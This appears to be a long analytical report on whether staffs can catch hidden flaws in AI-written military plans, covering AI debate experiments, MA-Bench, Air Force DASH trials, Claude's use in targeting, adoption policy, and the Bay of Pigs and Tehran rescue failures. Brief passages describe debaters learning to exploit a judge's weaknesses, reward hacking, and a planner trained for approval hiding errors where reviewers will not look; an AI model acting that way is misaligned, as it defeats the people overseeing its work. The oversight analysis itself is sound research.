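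Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 judgments that non-experts made about ten scientific and technical developments few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Each judge first chose between two statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judge chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

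Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. This supports the idea that an opponent helps a judge, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give. The judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. After the debate, about 75 percent of judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right, but only 28 percent of judgments were that confident.

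The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so a debate could not help them much.

Experiments with panels of judges suggest that a staff using several AI reviewers should collect their verdicts separately before letting them talk, though Carro and colleagues call the results preliminary. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, the only judge who was right gave up the correct answer in 26 percent of cases, while the only judge who was wrong adopted it in 18 percent. Requiring the copies to agree made the results worse, and accuracy fell from 93 to 82 percent on panels whose majority had started with the correct belief. Panels that mixed different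 models improved through discussion, at least when they had seven members. Among human judges, a vote weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3 percent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests an arrangement more like plan review. One model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem and answer.

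Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tried, raising the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, which is what a plan reviewer most needs. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the others, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges mostly repeated its opinion. Without a critic, one judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, but with a critic it did so in only 16 to 31 percent. Because they tested only five pairs, the researchers treat their explanation of why the critic helped some pairs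 and not others as a hypothesis.

They also found that a single criticism was as useful as a longer exchange. If the same is true of military plans, a staff with five days to evacuate a port could get most of the benefit of a longer debate from one independent objection, properly checked. But it may only be true when the objection can be specific. A critic of a computer program can name an input for which the program gives the wrong result. The judge can then see that the program is wrong even if nobody knows which line is at fault. The logistics officer at the port has no equally quick way to show that the plan fails.

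Neither experiment tested the obfuscated-arguments problem, because nobody constructed a long argument with an error that its critic could not find. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each debate ran to at most 600 words. If each of the port plan's 400 claims took 15 words to state, the claims alone would take 6,000. Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple and say it is difficult because it requires specialized knowledge, not long reasoning. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscation concern does not directly apply to their format, because the theory assumes a different structure and a different gap in computing power. They hope debate will eventually help with long-horizon planning but did not test it. The good results in both experiments are therefore little evidence of what would happen if a planner produced a long argument with a hidden error.

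Training debaters to win may also change the results. The debaters in both experiments had no such training, but Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 in which debaters did. In one, by Kenton and colleagues, training through debate reduced *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. In the other, by Wells and colleagues, it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

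### What carries over to a plan on paper

The judges read the agents' runs after they had finished. The record of each step included what the computer returned, so a false belief about a file was often followed by an error message a few lines later. A plan has no such record, so if the port plan overstates the strength of the ramp, the 20 steps that depend on it will read just as smoothly as if the ramp were strong enough.

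Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents repairing software still solved the task 72 percent of the time, while agents working on the command line did so 19 percent of the time. They attribute the difference to the failing tests and error reports that software tools provide. Within each group, agents succeeded about as often whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake. The researchers treat these comparisons as provisional, but if the comparisons hold, the staff should worry most about errors that give no signal.

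Executed runs also contain more errors to find, because one wrong step tended to lead to others. In software runs, a step was wrong 3 percent of the time after a correct step and 40 percent of the time after a wrong one. The faulty command-line runs prepared for Scout's training had an average of seven or eight wrong steps each. A random check is far more likely to hit one of those than one of two false claims among 400. Even so, the best judge found the exact step where the fault began in less than a third of the runs.

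The faults in TRAVERSE were also accidental. No agent had learned to put its errors where a reviewer would not look, but training an AI planner to win approval could teach it to do so. Its faults should therefore be harder to find than those in TRAVERSE, though this is an inference that nobody has tested.

In other respects, a military staff is better placed than the AI judges, which each read a record once and gave one answer. Officers can question the planner, compare the plan with past evacuations, or send an engineer to inspect the ramp. People may also be better at the task itself. The annotators' agreement of 0.73 on the first mistake suggests that careful readers can often find it, at least in a finished run. The four planners who graded briefs for *MA-Bench* agreed much less, but their task was too different for a direct comparison.

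The finding most likely to carry over to military plans is that many failures contain no wrong step. Such failures arise whenever reviewers judge each step on the evidence available at the time and the outcome depends on something else, even if the agents are careful and the judges are capable. Nobody knows how common they would be in military plans. DeepPlanning's itineraries would be an easy place to start measuring, because they are finished plans that nobody has carried out, and a program has already identified the ones that fail. Researchers could give them to experienced planners without the program's verdicts and count how many of the failing ones the planners approve.

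## AI-written military plans in trials and in use

A few tests have used military material directly, instead of stand-ins such as travel itineraries and software repairs. The most detailed is *MA-Bench*, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026. It covers only mission analysis, the early stage of planning. Planning experts invented ten crises, including one in which killings of civilians in Cuba lead the US to declare a no-fly zone. Twenty language models wrote briefs on these crises, and another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that the experts had written. Of these, 1,100 describe something a brief should contain and 157 describe a mistake it should avoid.

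### What the briefs left out

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the requirements right, and the weakest got 38 percent. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those the model had to piece together from several facts, and 33 percent of those it had to infer because no document contained them.

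The models did well on constraints (72 percent) but badly on decision points (38 percent) and on the information a commander needs before deciding (31 percent). A brief for the port evacuation would therefore probably include the fact that the task force has five days. It would be less likely to include the fact that the commander must decide by the second morning whether to send the buses to the airfield instead, or that this decision depends on an engineer's report about the ferry ramp.

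On average, a brief lacked about 59 of the 110 points it should have contained. The researchers sorted these gaps by searching the grader's explanations for key words. About 36 of the 59 were omissions, and only about one was an incorrect or unsupported statement. Another six or so were incomplete or in the wrong place, and the researchers could not classify the remaining 16 by key word. A reviewer who checked every sentence of such a brief would miss most of these gaps, because they did not involve a false sentence.

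In one example, from the Cuban crisis, a table in the source documents named seven governments and described what each would contribute, such as naval patrols or shelter for refugees. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited this passage three times but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners." A reviewer who looked up the citations would find that they point to the right place, but the officers who had to arrange the patrols would not know from the brief which governments to contact.

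Each model's briefs also contained, on average, three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical. Models were especially likely to make mistakes when listing known facts, where they fell into 44 percent of the traps. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as certain. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but came fifth overall, so the most complete brief isn't necessarily the most accurate. A reviewer with the source documents could catch many of these mistakes, since the documents mark which reports are unconfirmed.

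*MA-Bench* therefore gives direct evidence that military planning documents can fail by leaving out necessary content. It doesn't test for hidden false steps, because the experts who wrote each crisis scenario knew what a correct brief had to contain.

No human staff wrote briefs from the same documents, so officers might score higher or lower than 62 percent. The 3,000-word limit explains some of the omissions, since it left about 27 words for each required point. Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.1 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.51 to 0.70. Even when a point was left out for lack of space, a commander who read the short brief would not have learned it. Having the models reason for longer made little difference to the scores.

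Three of the paper's four authors work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI planning tools to the US military. Low scores for general-purpose models could help it sell specialized ones. But the company released all the documents, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so anyone can check the grading.

### What disagreement among planners means for review

The four planners who graded a sample of the briefs split two to two on 26 of 190 judgments, and their overall agreement score was 0.42. These figures imply that two planners gave the same verdict a little over 70% of the time on average, and that all four agreed on only about half of the judgments. Scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.60.

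If experts disagree this often about narrow questions, a single objection is weak evidence that a plan is flawed. The logistics officer who thinks the port plan will fail may be right, but the commander would have heard objections to a sound plan too. The verdict on a plan also depends on who happens to review it. A commander can reduce both problems by asking reviewers for written reasons and keeping a record of which objections later proved correct.

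When a majority of the planners agreed on a judgment, the AI grader agreed with them 78 percent of the time, about as well as the planners agreed with each other. A staff with a list of requirements could therefore let a model do much of the checking. But reviewers of a real plan don't start with such a list, so someone would have to write it first.

### DASH-2: thousands of options in an hour

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI on a faster and narrower kind of planning in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The tools were meant to help battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to the Air Force, AI made planning seven times as fast in DASH-1 without adding mistakes.

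In DASH-2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people working in the usual way produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

Not all of them would have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, told reporters that the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports his example, in which a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons under a cloudy sky. Clouds can hide a target from an infrared sensor. The weapon may have suited the target and the weather report may have been correct, so a reviewer would notice this small failure by interaction only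 by considering the weapon and the weather together.

The official account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, Henley says the software's accuracy was "on par" with that of people. Both accounts can be true, because people also propose plans that would not work. But the official article gives no error rate for the people, so readers cannot tell whether both did well or poorly.

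By its figures, a single change to the software would in one case have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so more than two thirds of the invalid ones had the same cause. Developers can easily fix such an error once they know about it, but until then, having more options does not protect a commander from it. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If the software doesn't account for clouds, all 300 may have that flaw, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

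Nobody could read that many options either, since checking one hour's output would take 100 hours at one minute per option. A commander would look at only a few top-ranked plans, so the software's ranking method would determine which plans a person saw.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48 percent

The third trial, in September 2025, produced the most quoted result. American, Canadian and British personnel tried to solve battle-management problems in a simulated conflict, with and without AI tools. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable.

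Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trials, explained afterward why the human figure was so low. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports his caveats:

- The organizers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Some tasks were standard, such as planning an airstrike, but another was to protect a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
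- Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure, but the best tools did not.
- The company behind the best tool had prepared the material for its software. It had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets, and translated the written passages.
- Generating a course of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's method for producing a plan that units can carry out. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

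The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Neither account gives the other tools' scores. The best human team may have done much better than 48 percent, and the average tool may have done much worse than 97 percent.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This made DASH-3 a poor test of whether the developers had solved a problem from DASH-2, in which the tools had failed to allow for clouds.

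A lieutenant who took part told Henley that some of the AI output was "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, cite this remark beside the 97 percent to argue that experienced planners still have to finish the plans. The two figures measure different things, since a plan can break no rules and still need a good deal of work. The lieutenant also did not say which tool she meant.

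Even a very good result on one step is weak evidence that the finished plan is sound. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right about 67 percent of the time.

### Who decided that a plan was viable

Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the courses of action. Neither its article nor Henley's says who the evaluators were, how many plans they judged, what rules they used, or whether they knew which plans machines had written. Those details matter because the *MA-Bench* planners often disagreed even when they had written criteria.

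Ohlund said the tools took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of aircraft and the routes. Most of these can be checked with arithmetic, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel to return. If the evaluators concentrated on such limits, the 97 percent means that the best tool nearly always stayed within them, while tired people working from memory often did not. That would be a real advantage, and one to be expected from a computer.

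A flaw spread over a long plan would probably not have shown up. Each course of action addressed a problem that people had at most an hour to solve, so it had far fewer steps than a campaign plan. Nobody carried the plans out, and the published accounts don't report whether anyone played them through to the end against a reacting enemy. If the evaluators could not see a fault in a plan, they would have counted it as viable, whether a person or a machine had written it.

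In the port example, the equivalent of DASH-3 would be asking the software for a new bus route within the hour because the coast road is under fire. A good answer would save lives, but it wouldn't show that the software could write the 60-step evacuation plan.

### Targeting in the Iran campaign

Militaries have since used language models in war, but the best-documented use is in choosing targets. During the US campaign against Iran in 2026, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Claude and Maven together generated and prioritized roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

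CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes a smaller role for the model. Its source, who had direct knowledge of the system, said that Claude mainly sifted and summarized intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. The Pentagon has not said exactly how it used the tools. In a video quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed only that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped sort through data.

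NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes Palantir demonstrations in which an analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy unit. The chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team as options, then works out routes and assigns jamming equipment. Palantir was demonstrating its own product, so this is not evidence that anyone planned operations against Iran this way.

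Unlike a campaign plan, a list of targets consists of many short claims, such as that a certain building is a missile depot, which an analyst can examine separately. Any error is therefore in a particular entry, though the analyst can still misjudge that entry, especially in a hurry. With 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a single reviewer would have 86 seconds for each and a team of 20 would have about 29 minutes, but the number of reviewers isn't public. On 28 February a strike, likely by the US, hit a girls' school in Iran. CBS News could not verify whether Claude had played any part. Even if it had, the flaw would not have been spread over a plan.

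That kind of flaw could arise in the plan as a whole. All 1,000 targets might be genuine military sites, and destroying them might still not achieve the campaign's aim. Reviewers can't tell whether it would by checking the targets one by one.

### AI in campaign planning

Thunderforge is the main US project for AI in large-scale planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, chose Scale AI to lead it, with Microsoft and the defense company Anduril as partners. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), the tools would help draft plans and wargame the alternatives, starting at the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. ExecutiveGov's *DIU Taps Scale AI for Thunderforge Program to Accelerate DOD-Wide AI Use* lists the intended work as developing campaigns, distributing resources across a theater, and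 strategic analysis. Such plans are long and their parts are connected, so a flaw in one part could spread to others.

The public evidence on how well Thunderforge works comes from its seller. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored advertisement for an e-book, claims a 36 percent saving in planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a short news summary, reports that a "leading defense research organization" independently tested planning teams, and that teams with AI finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups and did work that was at least as good.

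A controlled comparison is the right kind of test, and the result may well be correct. But the summary omits the organization's name, the number of teams and the method for measuring quality, and the test report does not seem to be public. The method for measuring quality matters most, because reviewers who read the finished briefs without a list of required contents could easily miss omissions. A fluent brief with 59 gaps might then seem as good as a human one.

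In November 2025, US Space Command brought together more than 70 leaders to use AI to help prepare its actual campaign order for 2026. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes how four teams worked with three AI tools over two days, switching tools after the first day. They had collected doctrine and manuals for the tools to use. Staff members then checked the output, in a process that one organizer called "AI generated, human curated." The article reports which team produced the most options, but not how many errors the checkers found or how they looked for omissions.

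The newest system is meant to cover both kinds of work. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said in its January 2026 AI strategy that a project called Agent Network would support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The launch announcement, Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is mostly about targeting. AI agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. The announcement promises rigorous testing but gives no results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes that concerns remain about how the department will govern such agents.

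| System or event | Documented or intended work | Public evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 and DASH-3 | Short battle-management problems | Official summaries with few details |
| Maven with Claude, Iran | Intelligence and targeting | No error rates in the public accounts |
| Agent Network | Targeting, with campaign planning also in its mandate | A promise of testing |
| Thunderforge | Campaign planning | The seller's claims and an unnamed tester |
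| Space Command's 2026 order | Campaign planning | An account of the process |

The evidence is therefore thinnest for the longest plans.

### Rules for adopting new models

US policy now pushes commands to adopt new models quickly. In its strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) calls for users to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It also requires officials to remove obstacles in areas that include testing and certification, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

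There is a good argument for adopting new models quickly. Models improve fast, and an old one may make more planning errors than a new one. Within the same family, newer or larger models usually scored higher on *MA-Bench*. A commander who has to use a two-year-old model may be worse off than one with a new model that few people have tested.

But replacing models quickly makes it hard to learn how far to trust a planner. A reviewer who can't find the flaw in a plan can still check how the same planner's earlier plans turned out. If a planner writes 59 plans for exercises and none of them fails, a command can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the planner's plans would fail under similar conditions. At one exercise a week, that would take more than a year. By then the command would probably have replaced the model, perhaps several times, and the record would apply only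 in part to the new one.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives more weight to testing AI for national security. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay." One of its four pillars is also assurance, meaning that AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Intelligence and defense officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI.

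Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for requiring agencies to deploy new models within a month and for naming no office responsible for assurance. The first criticism is mistaken, because the 30-day rule is in the January strategy, not the memorandum. The second is partly right. The memorandum makes several officials jointly responsible for an assurance strategy and for the testing methods, but puts no single office in charge. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority projects.

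Even good methods of this kind would not show whether a particular plan is sound. The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required under given conditions. If a test shows that a model writes sound plans 95 percent of the time, the commander at the port still has to find out whether the plan under review is among the other 5 percent.

### Whether officers will check

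*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Kane and Chaudhry write that research on people working with machines has documented it well. They expect language models to make it worse, because these models present recommendations fluently and with exact coordinates. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of officers who review AI-written plans. Results from people who monitor instruments or alarms may not apply to a staff that has days to read a document.

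DASH-3 offers a little evidence about automation bias, but it is ambiguous. Henley reports that many operators began as skeptics and came to trust the tools during the trial. If the tools were better than people at these problems, growing trust was reasonable. But the lieutenant said she changed her mind because the tools were easy to use and saved time, and a tool can do both while making serious errors. The organizers could have measured automation bias by mixing some faulty plans in with the sound ones and counting how many the operators approved. The published accounts mention no such test.

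High accuracy may make it harder to keep checking carefully. An officer who reviewed one plan a day from a tool that was right 97 percent of the time would meet a faulty plan about once a month. Most of these checks would find nothing, and the officer would have few chances to learn what a faulty plan looks like. In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, AI judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had given an opinion. It is not known whether officers do the same.

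Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programs, wants to begin with narrow uses, in which experienced people still have a good idea of what the result should look like. An officer can judge a single airstrike this way, but a 60-step plan is much harder to judge, and the case of the logistics officer at the port shows that someone who correctly suspects a fault may still not find it. Cropsey's sensible precaution would therefore keep AI away from the longest plans for now, or restrict it to parts of them that people can check.

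Others want to reduce the human role. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) call for moving humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop." As these terms are usually used, a person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop supervises and intervenes when something looks wrong. If every step of a plan looks sound, nothing prompts the supervisor to intervene.

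Richards and Arrington propose smaller staffs, in which AI would replace much of the work of producing information but the people who coordinate it and answer for it would stay. They warn that a small staff may cope badly if it loses a network link or a section chief during a crisis. The change would also weaken review. The officer who used to compile the fuel figures by hand is the person most likely to notice that the plan has no diesel for the buses' return trip, and AI would replace that officer's job. Richards and Arrington suggest trying the idea in one headquarters first, which would allow the military to measure the effect on review before copying it elsewhere.

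### Has an AI-written plan failed this way in practice?

No public report seems to describe a deployed AI-written plan that failed because of a flaw spread over many steps. The closest published cases are the unworkable courses of action in DASH-2, but those were short and someone caught them.

Such a case might not have come to light for several reasons. Militaries keep their plans secret. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security rules limit what is public about systems that produce whole courses of action, including any evaluations of them. Staffs have used language models for campaign planning only since about 2025, and many plans for major wars are never carried out.

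A flawed plan might also go unrecognized as the cause of a failure. If the port evacuation left 2,000 people behind, an inquiry could blame the enemy's early arrival, the ferry crews or bad luck, and each explanation might be partly true. Investigators could blame the plan only by showing that its steps could not have worked together, and they would need a record of which parts the AI planner had written before they could blame the AI.

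The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence either way about whether AI-written plans have such flaws. Claims that militaries are already acting on obfuscated plans rest on theory and on experiments in other fields.

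## Human-made plans that passed review and failed

Two American plans that reviewers approved and that then failed left unusually full records: the landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in April 1961 and the attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980. The records help show whether the reviewers missed the flaws or the people in charge knew about them and went ahead anyway.

### The Joint Chiefs' review of the Cuban landing

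Early in 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was preparing to land a brigade of Cuban exiles near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast. The exiles would hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and start uprisings against Fidel Castro. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent their evaluation of the plan to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* reproduces it. The Chiefs rated the plan part by part:

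| Part of the plan | Verdict | Condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | Should succeed | Needs surprise and correct intelligence on Cuban air defenses |
| Parachute landing | Should succeed | Assumes no opposition |
| Landing from the sea | Should succeed, even against light opposition | The troops had no amphibious training |
| Supply | Marginal at best | Inadequate against moderate, determined resistance |
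| Resisting the first attacks | Should succeed | Assumes that the Cuban Army is inexperienced |
| Holding the beachhead indefinitely | Should fail eventually | Unless there is a popular uprising or large reinforcements |

In their evaluation, the Chiefs gave the plan as a whole "a fair chance of ultimate success." They attached no number to this phrase and used it in two ways. In the detailed discussion, they expected the exiles to get ashore, and to carry on as guerrillas if Castro's forces drove them off the beach. They applied "fair chance" only to holding the beachhead long enough to start uprisings, because that depended more on popular support than on military strength. In the conclusions at the front, which a busy reader would look at first, the phrase covers the whole plan. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* adds a condition, missing from the printed evaluation, that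 significant local support must develop within two days.

Ten weeks before the landing, the Chiefs had identified logistics as the weakest part of the plan. Only 18 of the brigade's 826 men had supply duties, and the shipping left no margin for error. The Chiefs had not seen the troops and were relying on second- and third-hand reports, so they recommended sending officers to inspect the troops. The inspectors found more weaknesses in supply, and a logistics specialist then went to help.

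The Chiefs also stated a crucial assumption. Their list of Castro's aircraft contained no jets, and they warned that the air strikes could fail if he had jets and pilots to fly them.

On 17 April, the first morning of the landing, Castro's planes sank two freighters, one of which carried ten days' reserve of ammunition. The brigade ran short and surrendered on the afternoon of 19 April. General Maxwell Taylor led an inquiry into the failure, and his group's *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* traces it back through several causes. The brigade lost because it lacked ammunition, and the shortage was mainly due to the loss of the ships. Castro's aircraft were able to sink them because the exiles' bombers had not destroyed those aircraft, particularly the T-33 jet trainers, on the ground. The bombers had failed partly because officials had restricted the air strikes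 to hide the American role.

### A new landing site, reviewed in about an hour

On 15 March, Richard Bissell, who was directing the operation for the CIA, wrote in *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* that the plans he had presented four days earlier were considered politically objectionable. A new plan had to be less spectacular and include an airfield, so that the exiles could claim their bombers were flying from Cuban soil. After a hurried search, the planners replaced Trinidad as the landing site with Zapata, the swampy area around the Bay of Pigs.

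The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of the inquiry's fourth meeting says that the Chiefs spent about one hour on the alternative sites. They rated Zapata the best of these but still thought Trinidad offered the best hope of success. Their evaluation of Zapata did not mention air strikes. One participant told the inquiry that there was "no plan" at that stage, "only concepts."

General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Chiefs' staff, recalled in testimony that the review took up to 48 hours (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record*, ninth meeting). He thought that was long enough because the landing followed the same pattern in a different place. He agreed with a questioner that the staff had evaluated Trinidad carefully and had then viewed Zapata as the same plan adjusted for a new beach.

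But other parts of the plan depended on the place. In a planning document at the National Archives, the brigade was to withdraw to the Escambray Mountains if it could not hold Trinidad. When the Chiefs first heard the plan in outline, one of their main worries was that Castro would surround and destroy the exiles and that the US would then have to intervene openly. The option to retreat had addressed this worry, but from Zapata the exiles would have to get through a swamp before they could reach the mountains.

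General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, noticed the problem and asked how the force would get out. He was told that the men would fade into the swamp and move on to the mountains. Wheeler told the inquiry that he had given this less than a fair chance of working, and that nobody on his staff had studied in detail whether guerrillas could operate in the swamp. They had only heard that guerrillas used the area.

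Reviewers can easily make this mistake if they recheck only the steps that changed. In the port plan, this would be like moving the ferries to a different pier and checking only that the new pier is deep enough. The step that withdraws the soldiers from the coast road would read as before, even if the buses now needed that road for another six hours. An AI planner can revise a 60-step plan in minutes, so a staff that uses one will probably face this problem more often, although nobody seems to have measured it.

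### What the civilian leaders took the review to mean

McNamara told the inquiry that he had considered the operation marginal, and he put the chance of uprisings at four or five in ten. The Chiefs had written that ultimate success required either a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements. Without reinforcements, the plan therefore had at most a 50 percent chance of succeeding by his estimate, even if every military part went well. Suppose that each of the four parts that "should succeed" had an 85 percent chance, that an uprising had a 45 percent chance, and that all five were independent. The plan's chance of ultimate success would then be about 23 percent. The 85 percent is invented, but the Chiefs' mostly favorable ratings are consistent with a result that low.

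McNamara also believed that the Chiefs preferred Zapata to Trinidad, when they had concluded the opposite. President Kennedy may not have known their preference either. He approved a revised Zapata plan at a meeting on 16 March. When the inquiry asked whether anyone had told him at that meeting that the Chiefs still preferred Trinidad, the answer was "I don't think so."

The lack of paperwork made such misunderstandings more likely. According to Taylor's group, senior officials met without considering written operational plans and had no system for recording their decisions. McNamara blamed the lack of documents on secrecy and told the inquiry that in future he would allow no decision without a document.

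### Did the leaders overrule warnings they understood?

Some evidence suggests that the key decision-makers could see the flaws. McNamara said the leaders recognized they would be in trouble if a single ship was lost. He gave three reasons for going ahead: bringing the brigade home would have made the US look unwilling to help others fight Communism, there might never be another chance to overthrow Castro without using American troops, and the exiles could still fight on as guerrillas if the landing failed. *Meeting with President on May 16, 1961*, a draft record of Taylor's interim report, adds that Kennedy had many doubts but was under pressure to use the brigade quickly or disband it.

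J. D. Esterline, who supervised the CIA's planning, complained more bluntly to the inquiry about professionals' decisions being "set aside by people who know not whereof they speak." The quotation appears in a CIA history published by the National Security Archive, a research organization that collects declassified documents. If he was right, the Bay of Pigs was a failure of authority, and better methods for finding flaws would not have helped, because the people who could have stopped the operation already knew enough to do so.

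This explains the decision to proceed with a risky plan better than it explains the changes that made it riskier. When the inquiry asked McNamara whether officials had clearly understood the conflict between what the operation needed to succeed and the wish to hide the American role, he said, "Not really." The clearest example is the air strikes planned for dawn on the day of the landing, which Kennedy called off late, at a meeting that neither McNamara nor the Chiefs attended. The members of the inquiry agreed that Kennedy would not have canceled the strikes if he had understood how important they were.

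That judgment calls for some caution. Two members of the inquiry, CIA director Allen Dulles and Admiral Arleigh Burke, had helped bring about the operation and had reason to blame someone else's late decision. McNamara also doubted that the dawn strikes would have given the exiles complete control of the air.

The best explanation is probably that different people knew about different flaws, and nobody considered them together after each change. Burke said he had misgivings, but none that were crucial. McNamara agreed and spoke of a "gradual erosion of the plan." Restricting the air strikes made it easier to hide the American role, and relying on a few ships might have been acceptable with control of the air. Together, these choices left the reserve ammunition exposed to aircraft that had survived the strikes.

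The Bay of Pigs is therefore mainly a case of failure by interaction, with a good deal of accumulated risk. It also involved false claims, since Bissell admitted that the CIA had underestimated Castro's pilots and his army's speed and will to fight. Reviewers had pointed to the weak supply system and the danger from jets, so it was not an obfuscated argument in the strict sense. The Chiefs' warnings about supply led to some action, but their preference for the original site seems not to have reached the president.

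### Eight helicopters to rescue the hostages in Tehran

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US Embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The US military spent more than five months preparing a rescue. On the night of 24 April 1980, eight helicopters took off from the aircraft carrier Nimitz for Desert One, a site in the Iranian desert nearly 600 nautical miles away. There they were to refuel from transport planes, pick up the rescue troops and continue toward Tehran. The commander had decided that the mission would continue only with at least six working helicopters at Desert One.

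Only five helicopters were able to continue the mission. One crew landed in the desert and abandoned its helicopter after a warning of a possible rotor blade failure. Another turned back when its instruments failed in a dust cloud. A third reached Desert One with a hydraulic fault that nobody could repair in time. The commander called off the mission, and as the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a transport plane, killing eight men.

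The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) gives the findings of six senior officers, led by Admiral James Holloway, who had taken no part in the mission. One of their questions was whether eight helicopters, including two spares, had been enough. The answer depends heavily on how often a helicopter drops out. If each has a 10 percent chance of dropping out, independently of the others, there is a 43 percent chance that none does, a 38 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 15 percent chance that exactly two do. The mission can therefore continue 96 percent of the time. If each helicopter has a 25 percent chance of dropping out, this falls to 68 percent.

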